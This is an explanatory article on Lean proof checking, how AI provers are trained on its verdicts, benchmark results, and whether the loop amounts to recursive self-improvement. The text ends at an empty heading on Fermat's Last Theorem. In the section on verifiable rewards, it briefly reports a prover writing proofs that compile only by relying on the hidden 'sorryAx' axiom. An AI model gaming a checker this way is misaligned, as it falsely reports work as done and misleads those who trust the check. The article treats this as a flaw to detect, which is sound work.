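# Lean and other proof checkers as a target for AI mathematical reasoning, and their bearing on recursive self-improvement

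## What does Lean check, and how does that differ from an ordinary proof?

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical proof so that a small program checks every step. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct. Mathematicians adopted it, and AI companies followed because the checker can also grade the proofs a model writes during training. Some of the resulting proofs are too long for anyone to read. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Belief in such a proof has to rest on the checker, so it matters what the checker does and does not check.

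### Written and formal proofs

A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and it has done its work when trained readers find it convincing. Here is one, for the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let m and n be even. Then m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, so m + n = 2(a + b), which is even.

The proof never defines "even", and it uses the distributive law (2a + 2b = 2(a + b)) without stating it. Readers fill these gaps without noticing them. Research papers have much larger gaps, where "by a standard argument" can stand for several pages that only an expert could reconstruct. Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. This mostly works, but *Capturing properties of planar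 diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) notes that the "obvious" steps papers omit can hide subtle mistakes, which may go unnoticed for years or decades.

Every step in a formal proof follows a fixed rule, and the author writes it in a language that a program can read. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal system as a grammar for well-formed statements plus a set of inference rules, and likens it to the rules of chess or Go. A program can check whether a chess move is legal without evaluating whether it is good, and it can check a proof step in the same way.

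A Lean proof is longer than an ordinary proof and often harder to read. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), which presents a theorem that an AI system proved in Lean, describes a Lean file as code for a type-checker, not an explanation for a reader. Anyone who wants a readable paper has to extract the ideas from the code and then write the argument from scratch.

### The same theorem in Lean

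In Lean, the example needs a definition before anyone can state it:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n)
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `Prop` is the type of propositions, or statements one could try to prove. The first line defines "n is even" as "there exists a k with n = 2k". The theorem takes two numbers, m and n, and two assumptions, named `hm` (m is even) and `hn` (n is even). The conclusion comes after the colon.

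A proof follows the statement. Most people write it with tactics, commands that each build a part of the proof:

```lean
  := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The word `by` switches Lean into tactic mode, with "m + n is even" as the goal. The first `obtain` uses the assumption that m is even to get a number `a` with m = 2a, and names that equation `ha`. The next line does the same for n. The line `exists a + b` gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, so the goal becomes the equation m + n = 2(a + b). The last line replaces m with 2a and n with 2b, then expands the right-hand side with `Nat.mul_add`, the library's name for the distributive law. Both sides are now 2a + 2b, and no goal remains. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, compares the process to a game, with the goals as the board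 and the tactics as moves.

The tactics only produce the actual proof, which is an expression in a more basic language. In ordinary programming, the number 3 has type `Nat`, and a function that doubles numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement is any expression that has that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "there exists a k such that..." is a pair containing a particular k and a proof that this k works. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. Yang and colleagues therefore describe proof checking as essentially type checking, which is what a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a list.

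Here is a simplified proof term for the example. The tactics above generate a longer term because they rewrite less directly and spell out every type.

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm fun a ha =>
  Exists.elim hn fun b hb =>
  Exists.intro (a + b)
    (Eq.trans (congr (congrArg Nat.add ha) hb)
              (Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 a b)))
```

The whole proof is a function that takes two numbers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. The two `Exists.elim` lines unpack the assumptions, as `obtain` did, and `Exists.intro` pairs a + b with a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). The last two lines contain that proof. `congr` and `congrArg` turn the equations `ha` and `hb` into m + n = 2a + 2b, `Eq.symm` reverses the distributive law to give 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and `Eq.trans` joins the two equations.

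Lean checks the term by working out its type and comparing it with the theorem. If the fourth line had `a * b` instead of `a + b`, `Exists.intro` would require a proof that m + n = 2(a × b). The last two lines would still prove that m + n = 2(a + b), so Lean would reject the mismatch. If the definition instead had `3 * k` where `2 * k` should be, Lean would accept the tactic proof unchanged. It would be a correct proof that sums of multiples of 3 are multiples of 3, but under a misleading name.

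### From script to kernel

*Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the Lean manual, describes how Lean processes and checks a source file. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which involves expanding notation, working out the types the author left implicit, and running the tactics. The result goes to the kernel, a type checker for the core language and the only part of Lean that determines whether a finished proof is valid.

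The kernel is small because the elaborator fills in missing pieces and replaces recursive definitions with a few primitive operations before the kernel checks the result. Lean's own kernel is written in C++, and other people have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself.

This division of labour lets mathematicians use proofs from sources they don't trust. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a tactic can be enormous, buggy or based on a neural network without enlarging the code a user has to trust, because it must still produce a proof in the kernel's language. Strictly, this holds only for proofs that someone exports and re-checks. Without that step, the user also trusts the parser and elaborator. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. A lecture in a 2026 mini-course at VIASM, a mathematics institute in Hanoi, applies this to AI, explaining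 that the model and the search program around it can remain untrusted because only the kernel's check of the final term counts.

The kernel could still have a fault, or the formal statement may not be the one the mathematician had in mind. The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35.

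### Axioms and "sorry"

Every chain of proof ends in axioms, statements that the logic accepts without proof. Mathematics in Lean uses three, beyond the rules of the core language itself. The manual for Lean gives their exact form:

| Axiom | Formal content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | `(a ↔ b) → a = b` | Two propositions that imply each other are equal. |
| `Quot.sound` | `r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b` | If a relation r links a and b, they become equal once one groups things by r, as 1 and 13 do on a clock face. |
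| `Classical.choice` | `Nonempty α → α` | From the bare fact that a type has a member, one may take a member, with no method for finding it. |

Lean's library uses the axiom of choice to derive the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Mathematicians use this law constantly in ordinary proofs.

Users can add their own axioms to Lean, and one built-in axiom, `sorryAx`, proves any statement. Lean uses it when someone writes `sorry` in place of a proof, giving a warning but treating the statement as proved. A person or a model can therefore sketch a long argument as a series of claims, put `sorry` under each, confirm that the claims together yield the theorem, and fill in the proofs later. But a theorem can look finished while something it depends on still contains a `sorry`, and Lean's manual warns that the editor's check marks appear in that case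 too. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is still missing.

Most mathematicians, if pressed, would name ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) as their foundation. Logicians had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) points out that this result alone does not justify believing what Lean proves. ZFC plus the false-looking axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is also consistent exactly if ZFC is, yet no one should believe what that system proves. The paper proves a stronger result, that Lean's logic and ZFC with the extra cardinals prove exactly the same statements about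 whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who accepts those axioms and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture should therefore accept that the conjecture is true.

Their theorem concerns an idealised version of Lean's logic that Mario Carneiro, a logician and Lean developer, wrote down in 2019. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that the current version, Lean 4, has since gained two features that significantly affect the theory, so Carneiro's consistency argument no longer applies directly to Lean 4. This gap remains, though it seems more like unfinished routine work than a reason for alarm.

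### Mathlib, and how long formal proofs get

The example needed only one library theorem, but research mathematics needs tens of thousands, and most of those that exist in Lean are in Mathlib, the main shared library. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, reports that it had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions as of August 2026, many of them machine-generated, from 770 contributors. Yang and colleagues counted 161,483 theorems in late 2024, so the number of theorems grew by about three quarters in under two years. De Moura gives the library's length as over 2.2 million lines. Human reviewers vet additions, including definitions, which matters because the meaning of a theorem in Lean depends on the definitions it uses.

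The de Bruijn factor, a standard measure of the effort of formalisation, is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the written one. N. G. de Bruijn, who led the early proof-checking project Automath, thought the ratio might be as high as 10 or 20 but would stay constant from one chapter of a book to the next. Wiedijk (2012), in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, measured it on compressed files so that long variable names and blank space would not count. His values cluster around 4, with outliers at 0.44 and 8.8. He suspected that people choose texts that suit their software.

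Recent projects fit that suspicion better than de Bruijn's constant. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a factor slightly below 1, largely because earlier work had already supplied the background theory. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), about 240 lines of mathematics became about 650 lines of Lean, but one four-line proof became 40. The spread is wider in *FormaTheoria* (2026), part of an effort to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, where one single-page section of the source took about 5,000 lines of Lean with its supporting library and another took over 100,000. The length of a page's formalisation depends on how much its author took for granted and how much of that someone has already formalised.

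The length of a Lean proof also depends on who writes it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. He measured how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused, and how much of that reduction the proof already had. Mathlib's proofs had 73% of the possible reduction and OpenAI's had 31%. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures were 86% and 55%. He also found that 40% of the OpenAI proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, against 13% in Mathlib. This is one preprint by one author, and he finds that the extra length of the AI proofs comes mostly from heavier use of automation. Still, it suggests that a good part of the extra length is avoidable. The Fermat proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to DAPLab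 (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform that Claude used. Anthropic's figures put generated boilerplate at around 2.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof's length is much less of a problem for the kernel than for human readers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs independent checkers on an export of all of Mathlib, which is 112 million lines in the low-level format. The fastest checker finishes in 63 seconds, and several others take one to eight minutes.

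Checking a proof also finishes, except in some contrived cases. A proof term is a finite expression, and the kernel works through it piece by piece, using fixed rules to get each piece's type from the types of its parts. Comparing two types can take some calculation, such as reducing 2 + 2 to 4, but the core language restricts recursion so that the functions people define in it always finish. Lean's developers acknowledge in its manual that someone can craft code that makes the type checker run forever. They know of no case outside code written for that purpose, and the problem doesn't let false proofs through. A checker with a time limit counts such a case as a failure.

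Finding a proof is a different kind of problem from checking one, and no procedure can even decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. The claim that a given computer program eventually halts can be encoded as a claim about whole numbers, so Lean can express it. If the program halts, a proof exists, because one can write out the run step by step. If it never halts, there is no proof that it does, provided that Lean's logic proves no false claims of this sort. So a procedure that could tell which statements have Lean proofs could also tell which programs halt, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

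A program could still search for a proof by listing every possible expression in order of length and checking each with the kernel. It would eventually find a proof if one exists. Otherwise it would run forever, and an onlooker could never be sure whether a proof was still to come. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with length, so blind search is impractical for all but very short proofs. Mathematicians succeed by having good ideas about what to try. A model can learn to produce such ideas too, and a fast, reliable check on its attempts helps greatly in training it.

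### Lean as a target for AI

Lean is one of several proof assistants. Rocq (formerly Coq) uses a closely related logic and Isabelle a different one, and people have formalised major theorems in both. But de Moura observes that every AI system to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs has used Lean. As Lean's chief architect, he has an interest in saying so, though the systems he lists come from three separate companies: Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance. One likely reason is Mathlib, a single library that gives a model a large stock of compatible theorems to learn from and cite. Yang and colleagues also mention Lean's popularity among mathematicians, and the existing software for extracting training data from Lean proofs and for letting a model try tactics and see the result. Each new system then adds tools that make Lean the easier choice for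 the next.

The training method is usually reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. With Lean, the score can be as simple as whether the proof passed.

This is where recursive self-improvement comes in. The term refers to a process in which an AI system's gains in ability make its next gains easier or faster to obtain. A thermostat-like loop that repeats at the same level doesn't qualify, and neither does a system that people improve from outside at a steady pace. Discussions of AI and formal mathematics tend to run together three loops that might qualify:

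- A prover learns from its own proofs. It solves some problems, trains on the solutions, and can then solve harder ones. The loop needs a continuing supply of problems at the right difficulty.
- A system proves that a change to itself is an improvement before it adopts the change. Here the proof is about the system's own code or behaviour, and someone first has to write down in a formal language what "improvement" means.
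- Automated mathematics speeds up AI research, which then produces better automated mathematicians. How far this can go depends on how much of AI research consists of problems that a proof could settle, as opposed to experiments, engineering and access to computing power.

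## How does a proof checker train a model?

A prover is a model that writes formal proofs. It usually starts as an ordinary language model trained on a lot of mathematics and some Lean code, so it can answer a formal statement with something that resembles a proof. Most of these attempts fail to compile. Training uses the few that compile to improve later attempts.

### One round of training

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, makes a good example because its developers published their settings. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe rounds of reinforcement learning that go roughly as follows:

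1. The training program picks 256 formal statements.
2. The model writes 32 attempted proofs of each, or 8,192 in all. An attempt contains reasoning in ordinary language followed by Lean code, and can run to 32,768 tokens (word fragments).
3. Lean checks every attempt. A proof that passes earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
4. An update to the model makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

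The next round starts from the updated model. These rounds need statements to prove but no human-written proofs, which helps a lot because formal proofs are scarce. Researchers call this kind of signal a verifiable reward, meaning that a program computes it by checking the answer, without a person or learned grader.

The check has to be strict. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found that DeepSeek's smaller model wrote some proofs that compiled and contained no visible `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`.

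### The policy-gradient formula

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here means the model. The policy-gradient formula turns the rewards into a change in the model. In its simplest form, for one statement, it is:

> ∇J(θ) ≈ (1/G) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

- x is the formal statement, and yᵢ is the model's i-th attempt to prove it.
- G is the number of attempts, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all of them.
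- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly yᵢ when given x.
- rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, either 1 or 0, and r̄ is the average reward over the G attempts.
- J(θ) is the expected reward, which here equals the chance that an attempt passes.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to increase a quantity fastest.

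Each attempt shifts the parameters in a direction that makes that attempt more likely if its weight rᵢ − r̄ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The shift scales with the size of the weight. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and one passes. The average reward is 1/64, so the successful attempt gets a weight of about 0.98 and each failure gets about −0.016. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every reward equals the average, so every weight is 0 and the model doesn't change.

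Ren and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares attempts at the same statement with each other. This avoids training a second model to predict how well an attempt should do.

One weakness of the formula is that it weights every token of an attempt equally. A proof with nine good steps and a wrong tenth gets a reward of 0, and the update discourages the good steps along with the bad one.

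### When every attempt fails

If the model has a 1 in 100 chance of proving a statement, the probability that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. More than half the time, then, the computer time spent on that statement teaches the model nothing. For harder statements it is much worse:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All 32 fail | All 64 fail | All 1,024 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
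| 1 in 10 | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 53% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 90% |

More attempts help, but with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, a model needs about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of a single success. Ren and colleagues dealt with this partly by training only on challenging statements that the model could already prove some of the time. This keeps most updates useful, but it leaves out the problems that the model can't yet do. Much of prover design since 2022 has aimed to bring those problems within reach.

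### OpenAI's 2022 prover

Programs that learn chess or Go can play against themselves, so they always face an opponent of their own strength. A prover has no opponent, and OpenAI noted when it announced its 2022 prover that there is no obvious way to turn a statement that is too hard into easier ones to try first. OpenAI addressed this with a curriculum of statements without proofs. The statements varied in difficulty, and the hardest were similar to the problems it wanted to solve.

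The prover in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) wrote proofs one tactic at a time. It paired a search program with a model of 774 million parameters, tiny by current standards. At each step the program chose the most promising unproved goal, generated eight tactics with the model, ran them in Lean and recorded the goals that remained. It could repeat this up to 512 times per search. The program ranked goals by the model's prediction of how long the rest of the proof would be, on a scale from "no proof found" to "very short".

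A language model suits this search because there are infinitely many possible tactics, and some require the prover to come up with a new expression. In one competition problem, the goal was to prove that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n! is a perfect square. The prover proposed n + 1 as the square root, and Lean's algebra tactics completed the proof.

The training method was expert iteration, which is simpler than the policy gradient. In each round, the prover searched for proofs of every statement in the set. The developers added the successful searches to those from earlier rounds and to human proofs from Mathlib, removed duplicates, and retrained from the same base model instead of continuing from the latest one. In the formula, this is close to giving each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. The model still learned which branches to avoid from goals that a successful search had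 visited but left unproved, but it learned nothing from searches that found no proof.

Polu and colleagues first tried eight rounds of proof search and retraining on about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib. The share of held-out Mathlib theorems that the model proved in one search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. It rose by about two percentage points each time the number of rounds doubled, so the gains continued but slowed, which is not what one would expect from a runaway process. Using the same computing power for more searches without retraining solved fewer problems.

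Eight rounds of retraining on the hand-picked curriculum raised the best score on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, from 29.3% to 41.2%. The 29.3% was an earlier model's score on the validation half, with eight attempts per problem. People had chosen the curriculum to resemble the benchmark, so their choices account for some of the gain. Polu and colleagues suggested that continued self-improvement might mainly require producing enough suitable statements to prove, perhaps by machine translation.

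### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind used large-scale machine translation for AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of its Gemini model translated around a million written problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million, so the translator presumably produced many versions of each problem.

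This step is autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates written mathematics into a formal language. For training, the translation doesn't have to be very accurate. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so a bad translation can still be a usable exercise. If the translator drops the condition "n is positive" and the claim becomes false, AlphaProof can get its reward by disproving it.

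AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had used to master chess, shogi and Go. The model proposes tactics, and a tree search explores where they lead. The network has an encoder that reads the current state of the proof and a decoder that writes the output, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system.

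The notes also describe a change that mathematics requires. A chess player needs only one good move, but a tactic such as induction leaves two goals, a first case and a step from each case to the next, and the proof must establish both. AlphaProof handles this with a special node that passes the result for the hardest goal back up the tree, so a tactic can't look promising just because one of its goals is easy.

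A tree search of this kind has to divide its effort between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried. Vamshi and Yang's search uses a standard rule for this, choosing the branch n with the highest score:

> score(n) = Q(n) + √2 × √(ln N(parent) / N(n))

Q(n) is the average reward from that branch so far, N(n) is the number of visits to it, and N(parent) is the number of visits to the point where it splits off. Suppose one branch has averaged 0.6 over five visits and another got 0.2 on its only visit. Their scores are about 1.45 and 2.09, so the search visits the second branch next. If its rewards stay low, its score soon drops below the first branch's.

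Vamshi and Yang also measured how much a search like this adds when the model stays fixed. Each branch of their search was a step of a plan in ordinary language, rewarded according to how many complete proofs compiled and how a second model rated the step. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, 32 independent attempts per problem solved 18 of 659, and 32 attempts guided by the search solved 26. With 128 attempts, the figures were 22 and 36. The comparison is a fairly clean test of the general idea, though the search differs from AlphaProof's. A prover that finds more proofs also has more proofs to train on.

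AlphaProof did its main training over several weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. It continued training during the contest, using a method called test-time reinforcement learning. For each problem, it generated variations and trained on the ones it proved until it found a full solution.

On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) relayed examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: proving the claim only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, puts the number of such variants in the millions. In effect, the system builds a curriculum around one problem. Some variants have a realistic chance of producing a reward even when the original does not.

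People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

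One problem took minutes and others took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the Dong-A Ilbo that formal proving is slow because the system has to prove from scratch any result that isn't already in Lean.

By 2026 AlphaProof had become part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes this system, in which Gemini models write and revise proof sketches with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill individual ones. The general model plans the proof, and the specialised prover works on pieces small enough for its search.

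### Subgoals and lemmas

Splitting a proof into lemmas (intermediate results) raises the chance of success because the model can retry each lemma separately and keep the proofs that pass. Suppose a theorem needs three lemmas, and the model has a 1 in 5 chance of proving each. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds 1 time in 125, so 63 attempts produce at least one proof about 40% of the time. If the model instead makes 21 attempts at each lemma, it proves all three about 97% of the time. This assumes that someone has already found the right three lemmas, which is often the hard part.

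DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gets its lemmas from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that could plan a proof but struggled to complete one in Lean. V3 first reasons about the problem in ordinary language, then writes a sketch with `sorry` in place of each missing proof. For the sum of three even numbers, a sketch might look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_three (a b c : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) (hc : IsEven c) :
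    IsEven (a + b + c) := by
  have h1 : IsEven (a + b) := by sorry
  have h2 : IsEven (a + b + c) := by sorry
  exact h2
```

A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then works on each `sorry` separately, and can use `h1` as an assumption when it proves `h2`. If it fills every gap, the pieces form a proof of the theorem. Ren and colleagues collected several hundred theorems that the small prover couldn't prove as a whole but could prove in pieces. They joined each finished proof to V3's reasoning and used these examples to train the 671-billion-parameter main model before reinforcement learning.

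The subgoals also served as training statements, both with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions. This partly answers OpenAI's complaint that a hard statement doesn't come with easier ones, because a sketch of its proof supplies some even if the sketch never leads to a full proof.

During reinforcement learning, the model's finished proofs often left out lemmas from its plan. Ren and colleagues therefore added a reward, early in this training, for including all the planned lemmas. They report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially on theorems that need several steps.

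The main comparison is between having the model reason in words before writing Lean code and having it write the code straight away. On the test half of miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, the large model solved 82.4% of problems with reasoning and 73.8% without. On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 49 of 658 problems with reasoning and 16 without.

Reasoning makes each attempt about nine times as long, so comparing equal numbers of attempts isn't fair. But even 1,024 attempts without reasoning solved only 76.7% of miniF2F, while using more than three times as much text as the 32 attempts with reasoning, so the advantage seems real. It can't all be credited to subgoals or to reasoning, because the reasoning mode also had the extra stage of reinforcement learning.

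Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes lemmas the basic unit of both training and use. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), the model writes them as separate statements before the main theorem, rather than inside one long proof. Lean can then check which lemmas hold even when the whole proof fails, and the system can combine lemmas from different attempts.

Harmonic's Aristotle builds a proof one step at a time by tree search, guided by a model that reasons in ordinary language. *Aristotle* (2025) contrasts this with Seed-Prover, which writes a full proof and then revises it until Lean accepts it. Over the previous two years, the lead on benchmarks had gone back and forth between the two approaches.

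ByteDance's next version works in smaller steps. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model that submits one lemma at a time to Lean, stores it if it compiles, and uses it in later steps without rewriting it. The model can also search for existing theorems and test intermediate steps as it reasons. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that ByteDance trained the model itself to use these tools, which solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, the competition from which PutnamBench takes its problems.

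### Error messages

A proof with one misspelled theorem name gets the same reward of 0 as nonsense. But Lean also reports which line failed, why it failed, and what remained to be proved. A model given this message can try to repair the proof.

Suppose that 1 first draft in 100 passes and that the model can repair 1 in 20 of the others. Repair raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to almost 6%. Even if the second drafts use so much compute that there is only enough for 32 attempts instead of 64, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 53% to about 14%.

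*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) made this kind of self-correction one of its main methods. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which builds on its models, reports that the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1% of miniF2F without correction and 90.4% with it, given 32 attempts per problem. That removes about a fifth of the failures, but it is only five or six more solutions on a test set of 244 problems. An attempt with corrections also generates more text, so the comparison isn't at equal compute.

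Goedel-Prover-V2 used two other methods. One is another curriculum, which generates training problems of gradually increasing difficulty. The other averages the parameters of several models to preserve variety in the proofs they write. Variety matters because the 53% figure depends on the 64 attempts being independent. Training that rewards whatever worked before can make a model's attempts increasingly similar, and similar attempts tend to fail together.

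The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly above the 82.4% scored by DeepSeek's model, which is more than 80 times as large. The lead may not mean much, because the small model scored 82.4% when Vamshi and Yang ran it in their own set-up. Getting so close within months with a model this small is more interesting than the lead.

A model may not need to read Lean's error messages. Vamshi and Yang's search uses only the number of proofs that compile and never shows the model the messages. It solved 87.1% of miniF2F with 256 attempts per problem. Prover Agent, which does feed errors back, solved 86.2% with 260 attempts and the same underlying model. The two systems differ in other ways too, but on these problems the search without error messages did at least as well.

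*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes another system, APOLLO, which uses the proof checker's messages to find the failing block of a proof and repairs only that block.

### General models with access to Lean

In 2026, general models that could use Lean as a tool overtook many of the specialised provers. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple program that lets a model edit a Lean file, compiles the file after every edit, and returns the errors and remaining goals. When a submitted proof fails, a model summarises what worked and what didn't, and the work continues from there. The program doesn't tell the model how to split up the problem.

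Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. It solved 50, as many as AlphaProof, at an estimated cost of less than 30 cents per problem. How the model gets access to Lean mattered a good deal. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier program of the same type, but better in h1 at the same budget.

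Moalla and colleagues used existing models without training them further, so their results can't show which abilities the models learned from formal proofs and which they learned elsewhere. The results do weaken the case for building a separate prover, at least for anyone who can use a strong general model.

With this change, the original training loop would also take a lot of computing time. An attempt in h1 can involve hundreds of rounds of work, and the longest successful ones took up to 95 hours. A training round on DeepSeek's pattern, with 8,192 attempts of that length, would take almost 90 years of total running time, spread over many machines, and each attempt would still receive a reward of only 1 or 0. Training on problems this long would probably require intermediate rewards, and an obvious option is to reward lemmas that Lean has accepted.

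## What have AI systems proved in Lean so far?

By December 2026, AI systems had used Lean to solve competition problems, formalise famous theorems and settle open problems. These tasks require different abilities. A competition problem has a short solution that a very good student can find in an hour or two. Formalising a known theorem means following a written proof, sometimes for hundreds of pages, and filling in every step it omits. An open problem has no known proof to follow, and the statement may be false.

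### Benchmark scores

A prover benchmark is a fixed set of formal statements without proofs, and the score is the share that a system can prove. Some of the highest published scores belong to Leanstral 1.5, a free model that the French company Mistral built for Lean and released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* gives Mistral's own figures:

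| Benchmark | What it contains | Leanstral 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 competition problems, from high-school level to olympiads | 100% |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates | 587 solved (87%) |
| FATE-H | Algebra at master's level, such as group and ring theory | 87% |
| FATE-X | Algebra at doctoral level | 34% |

On PutnamBench, only Aleph Prover, a closed system, scored higher.

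Scores have risen fast. In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved only about 7% of PutnamBench. OpenAI's 2022 prover solved 41% of miniF2F, and a free model now solves all of it, so miniF2F no longer distinguishes between good provers.

Lean checks each proof, so these scores don't depend on a grader's opinion, though some benchmark statements have turned out to be defective. A bigger doubt is how much of the mathematics was in the models' training data. Solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, and a model trained on one may only need to translate it into Lean. The score would then measure skill at writing Lean more than at solving problems, and Mistral's figures don't show how much each contributed.

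The drop from 87% on FATE-H to 34% on FATE-X suggests that provers still struggle once a problem needs doctoral-level theory, but it doesn't show why. The mathematics is harder, and Mathlib probably also covers less of it, so the prover has to build more of the background itself.

The Lean project runs a newer benchmark, lean-eval, as a public leaderboard to which anyone can submit problems and proofs. The problems should be hard but usually not open, and the organisers openly prefer ones with a publicly available written solution. It must be possible to state each one mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of set-up. In early September 2026, Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, was first with 264 problems solved. One of them concerns real cyclotomic integers (certain sums of roots of unity) whose size, by a particular measure, lies between 2 and 76/33. That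 is much closer to research than an olympiad problem, but Axiom Prover probably had a written proof to follow. The ranking also doesn't compare systems at equal cost, because participants send in finished proofs.

### Sphere packing

The sphere-packing problem asks how densely one can pack equal balls in a given number of dimensions. Before 2016, mathematicians had answers only for dimensions one, two and three. That year Maryna Viazovska solved dimension 8, where the best packing fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She then solved dimension 24 with four colleagues, and she received a Fields Medal in 2022.

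In early 2026, human mathematicians and Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., completed Lean proofs of both results. In Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*, Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, writes that people set out the blueprint, a plan that breaks the written proof into pieces, and made sure that the right concepts were in place. Gauss then filled in the missing proofs. In the eight-dimensional case, it took days to do work that the human contributors had expected to take months.

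The project shows that an AI system could do the laborious part of formalising recent, Fields Medal-level mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that Gauss could have planned the formalisation, because people had already planned it. The comparison of days with months is also between a measured time and an estimated one.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

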